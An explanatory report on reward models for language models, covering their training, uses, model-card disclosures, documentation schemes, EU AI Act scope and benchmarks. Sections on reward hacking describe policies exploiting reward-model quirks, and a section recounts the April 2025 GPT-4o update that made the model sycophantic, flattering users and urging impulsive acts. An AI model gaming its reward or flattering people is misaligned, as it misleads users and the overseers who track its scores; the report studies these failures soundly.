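# What a reward model release should disclose so others can trust it

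## What is a released reward model, and what do its users depend on?

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number meant to indicate how good the answer is. Some reward models instead take two answers and return a judgment of which is better. Developers use these outputs to train language models, choose among candidate answers, filter training data and compare models.

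Building a reward model takes a lot of labeled comparisons. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on two sets of about 80,000 and 270,000 comparisons. Many developers therefore download a reward model that somebody else has published. The download contains the weights, which are the numbers that determine the network's behavior, and usually some code and a model card that describes the model. The policy is the language model that learns from the reward model's scores, or whose answers are selected using those scores.

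### Training on preference pairs

Most reward models start out as language models. A language model ends in a layer that turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a reward model, the developer attaches a much smaller layer that reads the internal state at the last token of the answer and returns a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common design.

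The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The labels contain no scores. The numbers come out of a statistical assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

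$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any score gap into a probability. Training then picks the weights that make the observed labels as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all pairs, the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one.

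| Score gap in favor of the better answer | Implied chance that a judge prefers it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Both answers share a prompt, so adding ten to the score of every answer about cooking and subtracting ten from every answer about law would leave the loss unchanged. A 7 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a 7 on another. Scales also differ between models, so *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) does not compare score margins across the 27 models it tested. Calibration has to be measured separately to determine whether a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scored answer is preferred for a given model.

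People usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which it gives the best answer the highest score. Random guessing scores 50% when there are two answers to choose from and 25% when there are four. A correct ranking counts the same whether the gap between the scores is small or large.

### The main forms

The design above, which outputs a single number, is called a scalar classifier. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) models are of this kind and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An earlier Skywork model was one of the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pool in July 2026.

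The other was ArmoRM, a multi-attribute regressor. A model of this type predicts several ratings for an answer, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then combines them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an extra layer sets the weight of each attribute according to the prompt. A user can in principle look at the separate ratings, but the policy usually trains only on the combined score.

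A generative reward model writes out reasoning before its score or verdict. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt with instructions to compare two answers, explain the comparison and finish with A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order, but the model may not follow them. A verdict alone doesn't show the size of the gap between the two answers, but developers can get a measure of it from the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

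A general model can also score answers using a rubric, without the special training. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes using this method for controversial topics. The developers gave Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, the eleven articles of a "Swiss AI Charter" and asked for a rating from 1 to 9 with no explanation. The final score was the average of the nine digits, weighted by the probability the model put on each, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would make 7.4. To check the judge, they had a model make a good answer worse step by step and looked at whether the scores fell. Direct comparisons of two answers did slightly better than single ratings but took more computation, so the developers rated every answer singly and compared only the top five directly.

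Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail scalar ones on reward model tests. By 2025 the difference was small among the top models. In Malik and colleagues' ranking, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier led with 84.1, LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter language-model judge, scored 82.1, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5.

Reward models for mathematics and code also differ in what they score. An outcome reward model estimates whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model scores each step leading to it.

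### What each use asks of the scores

Best-of-N is the simplest use. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Best-of-N only requires the reward model to rank the right answer first among answers to the same prompt, so doubling the scores or compressing their range would not change which answer is chosen.

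Data filtering also starts with several answers to each of many prompts, and the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the answers that score best. The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt, which amounts to running best-of-N on every prompt, or keep the best answers overall. The choice matters because the second option compares scores across prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how those scores compare. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the five highest scores overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would not change the loss, but the five highest scores would then include all four of that prompt's answers and only one other.

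Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The altered policy then writes new answers and the loop repeats. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers add a KL penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective, which in the notation used here is to maximize

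$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the policy before this training. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

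This objective depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The policy that maximizes it takes the reference policy's odds between any two answers and multiplies them by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. Malik and colleagues trained with β = 0.05, at which a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7 and a gap of 0.2 by about 55. Doubling every score has the effect of halving β. Real training runs stop well short of the maximum, but the effect is in the same direction.

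The gaps between scores also limit how fast a policy can improve. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve a policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores raised to the power −1/3. This variance is taken over the answers the policy is likely to write, and equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. Cutting it by a factor of a thousand raises the minimum time tenfold. A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can therefore train a policy very slowly if it scores all the likely answers almost alike, and a less accurate one can train it faster. The proof that a less accurate model can do better uses a simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters pointed the same way. The variance also depends on the policy, so a release cannot give a single figure that applies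 to all users.

The remaining use is evaluation, in which several models answer the same prompts and someone compares their scores. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports such scores for five model setups on 3,854 prompts, using a downloaded Skywork V2 model as the scorer. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model came first, but second place depends on whether models are ranked by average score or by how often they wrote the top answer. A smaller Qwen model had a higher average than a Llama model (17.58 to 17.32), but the Llama model wrote the top answer to more of the prompts (28% to 22%). The Llama model also wrote the worst answer more often. The two rankings can differ because an average reflects the size of the gaps between scores and a count of first places uses only their order.

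### Errors that come with the download

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* then treats the Skywork model's rankings as "ground truth" for training. If the Skywork model ranked a worse answer above a better one, no later step in the pipeline could reveal the error. The only visible defect was exact ties, which appeared in 11.5% of the prompts. The model ran in a 16-bit number format that spaces scores between 16 and 32 an eighth of a point apart, so smaller differences were lost. Ties are easy to find and discard, but a wrong ranking with a clear gap between the scores looks the same as a correct one.

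The Apertus developers also scored training answers with a downloaded Skywork V2 model, so people do this when building real systems, not just as a shortcut in lab experiments.

Someone who downloads a reward model can't rely on watching its score to catch problems, partly because the score comes without reasons. The bigger problem is reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that don't make answers better. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that score well because of a quirk in the reward model's training. During reinforcement learning, the developer watches this score, which rises whether or not the answers improve. Lambert contrasts reward hacking with overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and testing it on new ones exposes the problem. A policy that has learned to exploit a weakness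 in the reward model will do so on new prompts too, so scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model doesn't reveal the problem. With enough optimization, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

Selecting answers by their reward scores can make a rare error common. Suppose 1 in 100 of a policy's answers has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. On a test set of random pairs, this lowers ranking accuracy by at most about two points, which few people would notice. But choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers (best-of-16) returns a flawed one 15% of the time, and best-of-256 does so 92% of the time. Over a long training run, random errors in the scores mostly cancel out, but the policy can learn an error that is always in the same direction.

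### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case of this from its own training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

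OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, each with a weight, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how a small shift in them can change which answer is rewarded more. If the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher, the honest answer wins by 0.25 points with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but loses by 0.25 with weights of 0.5 each.

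The offline tests, which covered areas such as math, coding and chat, generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model on the strength of the test and trial results. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

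OpenAI never released this signal. The explanation is OpenAI's own "early assessment", and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the causes. The case is still relevant to releases because OpenAI was in a much better position than a downloader would be. It knew what it had changed, heard from users within days, and could go back to an earlier version. Somebody who downloads a reward model with the same lean toward agreeable answers knows only what the release discloses about how it was made.

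### Better benchmark results and safe behavior

The problem at OpenAI was with behavior, but the tests that passed mostly measured ability. Users of a reward model may want it to produce a policy that scores better on benchmarks, or one that behaves safely, which includes not flattering people, discriminating or helping with harmful requests. They can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

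Malik and colleagues, for instance, ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models and found a strong correlation (0.87) between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the results of the answers it selected on seven benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover mathematics, code, instruction following, chat, reasoning and factual recall. None tests safety, although RewardBench 2 has a safety section.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models' standing on the original RewardBench with their results on safety, morals and stereotypes. RewardBench standing correlated fairly well with accuracy on labeled questions of safety and morals (a rank correlation of 0.80), less well with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56), and if anything negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). These figures describe how reward models score prepared pairs of texts. Finding out how a policy behaves after training on those scores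 requires training the policy.

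## What do reward model releases disclose today, and what are they asked to disclose?

Most of what a downloader can learn about a reward model is on its model card. Eight cards from three publishers, for releases between 2024 and 2026, show how much publishers disclose there. Skywork, which belongs to the Chinese company Kunlun, published its v0.2 models in 2024 and *Skywork-Reward-V2* a year later. In 2024, NVIDIA released two models that return numerical scores, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*. It then turned to generative reward models, releasing one with 32 billion parameters in October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and larger ones in December 2025 and June 2026. The last card, *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*, is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, and describes some of the models that Malik and colleagues trained for RewardBench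 2.

### What the cards contain

| Release | Preference data | Data public | Benchmark results | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2 (2024) | 80,000 pairs from named sets | Yes | RewardBench 94.3 (27B model), 93.1 (8B) | Not given |
| Skywork V2 (2025) | 26 million pairs, sources not named | No link | Seven benchmarks, average 85.8 for the main 8B model | Not given |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | HelpSteer2 | Yes | RewardBench 92.0 | English |
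| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (2024) | HelpSteer2 | Yes | RewardBench 94.1 | May not work outside English |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle (2025) | HelpSteer3 | Yes | RM-Bench 86.2, JudgeBench 81.4 | English |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM (2025) | HelpSteer3, LMArena votes, safety pairs | "To be released" | RM-Bench 87.3, JudgeBench 87.4 | Not given |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-GenRM (2026) | Update of an earlier NVIDIA set | Planned | Benchmarks not named | Ten languages |
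| Ai2 RewardBench 2 model, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | Tülu 3 pairs, Skywork v0.2 pairs, or both | Yes | RewardBench 2: 72.8, with six subscores | English |

The cards have much less on how the models behave outside a benchmark.

| Release | Overlap with test sets | Length or style | Results under optimization | Policy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2 | 4,957 pairs removed | None | None | None named |
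| Skywork V2 | Not mentioned | RM-Bench, overall score only | None | None named |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Not mentioned | Negative weight on verbosity, no test | None | None named |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Not mentioned | None | Policy's Arena Hard score, in a blog post | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | Not mentioned | RM-Bench: 88.9 Easy, 83.4 Hard | None | None named |
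| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | Not mentioned | RM-Bench: 94.0 Easy, 77.4 Hard | Left to a technical report | Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-GenRM | Not mentioned | None | Left to a technical report | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Ai2 RewardBench 2 model | Not mentioned | None | Best-of-N and PPO, in the paper | Test policies, in the paper |

Columns for exploitable features and for calibration would be empty in all eight rows.

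Skywork's v0.2 card is the most specific about data. It names every public set the developers drew on and explains how they chose among the pairs. For math, code and other topics, they kept the samples that the reward model ArmoRM had scored highest. For WildGuard, a set of adversarial safety prompts, they trained an early reward model on the other sources and kept only the pairs where it already preferred the answer labeled better. According to Skywork, this improved the safety score on RewardBench and largely preserved the other scores. A reader can tell from the card, but not from the benchmark table, that the training data lack the WildGuard pairs that the early model ranked against their labels, and that any answers ArmoRM overrates were more likely to be included.

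The V2 release used 325 times as many pairs, but its card gives far less information about them. It attributes the pairs to "a large-scale human-LLM synergistic pipeline" and lists no sources.

Even simple facts need checking. Both of NVIDIA's 2024 cards list HelpSteer2 as the training set, but one gives its size as ten thousand pairs of answers (about 20,000 answers) and the other as 37,120 answers.

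For its 235-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA (2025) lists human-labeled HelpSteer3 data, votes from the public comparison site LMArena and "additional safety preference data", without saying how much of each it used. The card for the June 2026 model is many times longer, but most of the extra length concerns the underlying language model. NVIDIA (2026) reports 226 datasets and 14.8 trillion tokens in the training corpus and describes the preference data in two sentences. It says the data is an updated version of a set it had already released, and promises to release the update.

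### What the scores on the cards can tell a user

Ai2's card covers 18 versions of the same model, all available for download, and gives the training data, learning rate and subscores of each. The other seven cards each give one run per model. Three of Ai2's versions were trained on the same data (Tülu 3) with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but they score 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7 on RewardBench 2. The card lists no difference in training that would explain the spread, so it is probably due to chance, such as the order of the training examples. A gap of 3.7 points between near-identical runs is a reason to distrust small differences on a leaderboard.

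The subscores matter too. Ai2's default version has the best overall score (72.8) and scores 89.6 on safety. Another version scores 72.4 overall and 94.2 on safety, but ten points lower than the default on questions with several equally good answers. Someone training a policy to refuse harmful requests might reasonably prefer that version, and can only find it because Ai2 published the whole table.

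In its V2 model card, Skywork advises against using its highest-scoring model in production but doesn't give a reason. The model, one of eight in the release, has the highest score in the card's table on all seven benchmarks and averages 88.6, compared with 85.8 for the model Skywork recommends. Skywork calls it experimental and trained it on the complete set of 40 million pairs after flipping the labels on about a third of them. The benchmark scores don't explain the warning, and the card gives users no other measurements.

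The closest thing to a test of style in the cards is their RM-Bench results. RM-Bench presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate forms. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy column, and the wrong answer does in the Hard column, so a large drop from Easy to Hard suggests that style affects the model's scores. NVIDIA's 32-billion-parameter model drops by 5.5 points, while its 235-billion-parameter model, which is newer and has a higher overall score, drops by 16.6. NVIDIA reports these figures without explaining the columns, so a reader who doesn't know the benchmark might choose the larger model for its overall score without realizing that it is more sensitive to style.

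The 340-billion-parameter model rates answers on five attributes, and NVIDIA suggests weights for combining them into one score: 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Padding an answer could still raise its score, even though the negative weight seems intended to discourage it. For example, if a longer version gains one point on verbosity and, because it looks more thorough, half a point on correctness, its score loses 0.33 and gains 0.37. NVIDIA could have measured whether padding raises the correctness rating, but the model card includes no such measurement.

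Users fill some of these gaps themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, used a Skywork V2 model as the reward and added a penalty that grows with answer length. The developers also scored three public preference datasets with the Skywork model before choosing prompts, and tracked results on a separate set of prompts during training. Skywork's card recommends none of these steps, and its usage advice covers which model size to choose, a 16,384-token limit and leaving out system prompts.

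The code examples are the only information a user has about calibration. In one of them, the two v0.2 models score a right and a wrong answer to a word problem about apples. The 27-billion-parameter model scores the right answer 9.1 points higher, and the 8-billion-parameter model scores it 22.9 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps correspond to chances of about 1 in 8,600 and 1 in 9 billion, respectively, that a judge would prefer the wrong answer. Both models ranked the answers correctly, but 1 in 9 billion is not a credible probability.

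Naming the policy that a reward model was used to train is the one disclosure practice that has clearly improved. NVIDIA's 2024 cards don't name one. Users had to read NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* to learn that the 70-billion-parameter model was used to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which scored 85 on the chat benchmark Arena Hard. The cards for the larger generative models do name the policy. The December 2025 model was used to train Nemotron 3 Nano, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) lists Nemotron 3 Super for the March 2026 version. The June 2026 model was used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra and was itself built from an early version of Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a company is willing to train its own flagship with a reward model, that is some evidence that the policy's benchmark results improved. It is weaker evidence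 that the policy behaves safely, and people who download the reward model may use it with different policies and settings.

### How NVIDIA fills in its bias and risk fields

NVIDIA's model card format is more demanding than most publishers'. *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++* describes how NVIDIA developed the format in 2020 by adding four "subcards" to the usual overview, for bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. The bias subcard is supposed to cover steps against unwanted bias, and the explainability subcard has fields for technical limitations, performance metrics and known risks. A reward model's weaknesses would fit well in these fields.

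NVIDIA entered "None" on the 70-billion-parameter model's card both for measures taken against unwanted bias and for participation of adversely impacted groups in design and testing. The performance metrics are "Throughput and Latency", which concern speed. The only technical limitation listed is that the model "may not work for non-English languages". The field for known risks warns that the model may produce "socially unacceptable or undesirable text", although it outputs only a single number.

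The overview page for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, has the same problem. Its limitations section warns that the model may "return toxic responses especially when prompted with toxic prompts", although the model only returns ratings. The explainability subcard was adapted for a reward model. It lists accuracy among the metrics and warns that the model "may produce scores that are biased or incorrect". That is the right kind of risk to disclose, but the warning would help users more if it included an example of a prompt or a type of answer that gets a wrong score. The safety subcard lists "Reward Modeling" as the application and "None Known" for life-critical uses, and otherwise covers licensing and access to the data.

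Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM*, the card for a reward model from the OLMo 2 family, has a results table that lists 17 language models and no reward model. Its risk section warns of "problematic outputs", and its sample code sends the reward model the question "What is the capital of France?" Ai2 most likely copied this material from the cards for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models, since it released them in the same batch. A reader who sees a completed risk section may conclude that somebody looked into the risks of this model.

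Automation may spread the problem. An NVIDIA post describes a model card generator that reads a model's code and documents and fills in a Model Card++ in about a minute. In NVIDIA's tests, the tool completed 91% of the fields, and 76% of those were correct. When it had only the code, completion fell to 61% and accuracy, on a stricter measure, to 28%. The tool marks a field "not found" when it lacks the information, which is better than guessing. But it can only collect what the developer has already written down, so if nobody ran a length test, the card will not report one.

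### What the documentation schemes ask for

Model cards originated in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others. According to NVIDIA's summary, the paper asked developers to document intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data, limitations, ethical considerations and performance for different demographic groups. The concern was that a model, such as a face detector, could work well for some people and badly for others. A reward model mostly affects people indirectly, by shaping the policy they talk to.

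Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, from the site where most of these models appear, similarly defines bias as "a stereotype or disproportionate performance (skew) for some subpopulations". A preference for long answers doesn't fit this definition because it doesn't single out any group of people. Developers could still report it as a "limitation", which the template defines as a likely failure mode, or under "factors", a field for characteristics that will influence how the model behaves. There is also an optional field for downstream use. The template therefore leaves room to report length bias, calibration and reward hacking, but no field prompts for them, and in practice developers leave them out.

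*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and others, proposes questions about who collected a dataset, how, from whom and for what purpose. For a preference dataset, the useful answers would be who labeled the pairs and under what instructions. A datasheet doesn't show what the reward model learned from those labels. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started in 2023 by a Stanford-led team of researchers, grades major developers on 100 indicators of openness. Each company's grade is based on a flagship model, so a reward model released separately isn't graded.

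*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes the scheme that fits best, though it is the least used of them. Developers would write a document about what a system optimizes for, with six sections: basic details, the intent of the optimization, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Several of the questions apply directly to reward models. Developers should list known instances of "reward hacking" in the domain and explain how the system avoids them. If the reward combines several terms, they should explain how they decided on the scaling. They should also justify how far offline tests support conclusions about the deployed system.

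OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update would have been more informative if it had answered these questions, because it left out the weights on its reward signals, which are the scaling that Gilbert and colleagues ask about. OpenAI also keeps the reward signals themselves private, as is normal at frontier laboratories, and the system cards for major models focus on tests of the finished policy.

Reward Reports are also hard to apply to downloadable reward models, because Gilbert and colleagues designed the format for deployed systems. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. They worked with its designers on questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline. A single organization could answer all of these. For a published reward model such as Skywork's,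 the publisher knows how it built the reward and the user knows how the policy behaves after training, so neither can complete the report alone. Gilbert and colleagues also want a changelog that records each update and the reason for it. A publisher could keep one on the model card and add failures as users report them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes documentation duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists four of them. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

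artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Besides architecture, license, computing resources and energy use, providers must describe the main design choices and their rationale, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also describe how they obtained and selected the data, how many data points there were and, where applicable, how they looked for biases. For a reward model, an honest answer to the question about optimization would be very useful.

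A reward model may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act, whose definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more concrete criteria. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. The law firm Freshfields adds that models for a narrow task, such as speech transcription, do not qualify even above that threshold.

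A scalar reward model almost certainly falls outside. Its base model may well exceed the compute threshold, but the developer has replaced the layer that produced words, so the reward model can't generate language. It also has only one task, scoring answers.

A generative reward model does write text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. NVIDIA's June 2026 model uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, and the corpus has 14.8 trillion tokens, so one pass takes

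$$6 \times (55 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about 50 times the threshold. The model therefore meets both parts of the Commission's test. NVIDIA could still argue that judging answers is a single task. Against that, the model judges answers on any subject in ten languages, and it needs much of a general model's ability to do so. The Commission treats exceptions as rare, which favors counting it as general-purpose, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

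Most publishers have a second reason to be exempt, because they start from somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this threshold as a stand-in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training a reward model takes far less compute than that. Even if each of the 52 million answers in Skywork's V2 data ran to the full 16,384 tokens, one pass with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is about 6% of the roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$ Meta used to train the underlying Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's two generative models from 2025 also modify another company's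 model, Alibaba's Qwen3. The June 2026 model is different because NVIDIA made the base model too.

There is also an exemption for open releases. A provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. The copyright policy and the summary of training content are still required, which may be one reason NVIDIA's card for the June 2026 model describes its pretraining data in such detail. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ operations, about twice the estimate for NVIDIA's model.

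The Act can still apply indirectly to a downloaded reward model. If a company uses one to train its own general-purpose policy and keeps the policy's weights closed, it must document its training methods, its main design choices and what the policy is designed to optimize for. It could hardly do that without describing the reward model. The company must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but doesn't have to make it public. For anything about the reward model that it didn't test itself, the company would have to rely on the reward model's card.

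## What do reward model benchmarks measure, and can their scores be trusted?

Seven of the eight model cards give scores on named benchmarks, and most of those seven offer little other evidence that the model works. Each benchmark is a fixed test set of prompts, with two or more answers to each prompt and labels that mark the better answers. The score is a ranking accuracy, which measures how often the reward model agrees with the people or automated systems that produced the labels.

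### From a prompt to a point

For one type of item in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took a question that a real person had asked a chatbot and added a constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Language models wrote answers, and a short program checked which ones obeyed the constraint. The developers kept one answer that did and three that didn't, then read the item to make sure that obeying the constraint hadn't made the answer worse in some other way.

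A reward model scores each of the four answers separately. If it gives the right answer 3.1 and the wrong ones 3.4, 2.8 and 1.0, it gets no credit, because one wrong answer scored higher than the right one. If it had scored that wrong answer 3.0 instead of 3.4, it would have received the full point. RewardBench 2 has 160 items of this type, and accuracy on them makes up a sixth of the final score.

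Most older benchmarks compare two answers at a time. In this example, the right answer scores higher than two of the three wrong ones, so the model would get two out of three points on a pairwise test. Adding more wrong answers to the same questions therefore makes a test harder. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks 94% of pairs correctly would get about 83% of four-answer items right, because 0.94³ ≈ 0.83.

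### Where the labels come from

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Source of labels | Answers per item | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | Mostly existing test sets | Checkable flaws in the worse answer | 2 | 50% |
| JudgeBench (2024) | Existing exams and coding tests | Correctness of the answer | 2 | 50% |
| RMB (2025) | Real users, mostly from the chat collection WildChat | Ratings by GPT-4 | 2, or at least 3 | 50%, or at most 33% |
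| RewardBench 2 (2025) | About 70% unpublished user prompts | Programs, language models and people, depending on the domain | 4 in five of six domains | 25% in those five |

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is better for a reason that people can verify. For example, one answer might be a working program and the other a version with a bug. Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on leftover portions of preference datasets, where accuracy tops out at 60 to 70% because the people labeling the answers disagree so often.

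RewardBench's final score averages four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), so each of the 358 chat items counts about 5.5 times as much as each of the 984 coding items. The original score also included a fifth section of older preference data at half weight. ArmoRM, the leader at the time, scored 89.0 with that section and would have scored 90.8 without it. The RewardBench scores on Skywork's v0.2 model card exclude the fifth section.

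JudgeBench, which Sijun Tan and colleagues published in 2024, was originally a test for language models acting as judges. It contains pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and each pair's label depends only on which answer is correct.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *RMB* to cover more of what people ask for, including requests with no single correct answer. They collected about 3,200 prompts in 49 scenarios, had 14 language models answer them, and used GPT-4 to rate each answer on a five-point scale. This produced more than 18,000 pairs of answers, plus lists in which the reward model must rank one good answer above at least two worse ones. The lists are much harder. On helpfulness, GPT-4o got 82% of the pairs right but only 64% of the lists.

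GPT-4's ratings are a weaker standard than a working program. Zhou and colleagues had people judge 200 pairs, and those people agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. Skywork's highest-scoring V2 model, trained on 40 million pairs ("V2-40M"), scores 89.3 on RMB, so it agrees with GPT-4 more often than people do. Noise in individual people's judgments may explain some of this, but at that level a higher score could also mean that a model imitates GPT-4's ratings more closely. Similarity to GPT-4 may also help explain why GPT-4o led the original RMB ranking.

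The two benchmarks also measure safety differently. In RewardBench, most safety items pair a refusal with a harmful answer, and the rest check that the reward model doesn't favor refusing harmless requests. RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless but one handles the situation better, such as by responding with care to someone who mentions self-harm. Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.8 on RewardBench's safety section, but 75.9 on RMB's harmlessness pairs and 60.3 on its harmlessness lists. Someone who wants a policy that behaves safely would learn more from the RMB scores, though neither benchmark involves training a policy.

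### RewardBench 2 and its leaderboard

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | How the developers decided which answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked every item |
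| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | By hand; several answers are right |

Some labels were checked more than others. In Focus, the largest domain, the developers checked the method but not every item. The six domains count equally, so one instruction-following item affects the overall score as much as about three Focus items.

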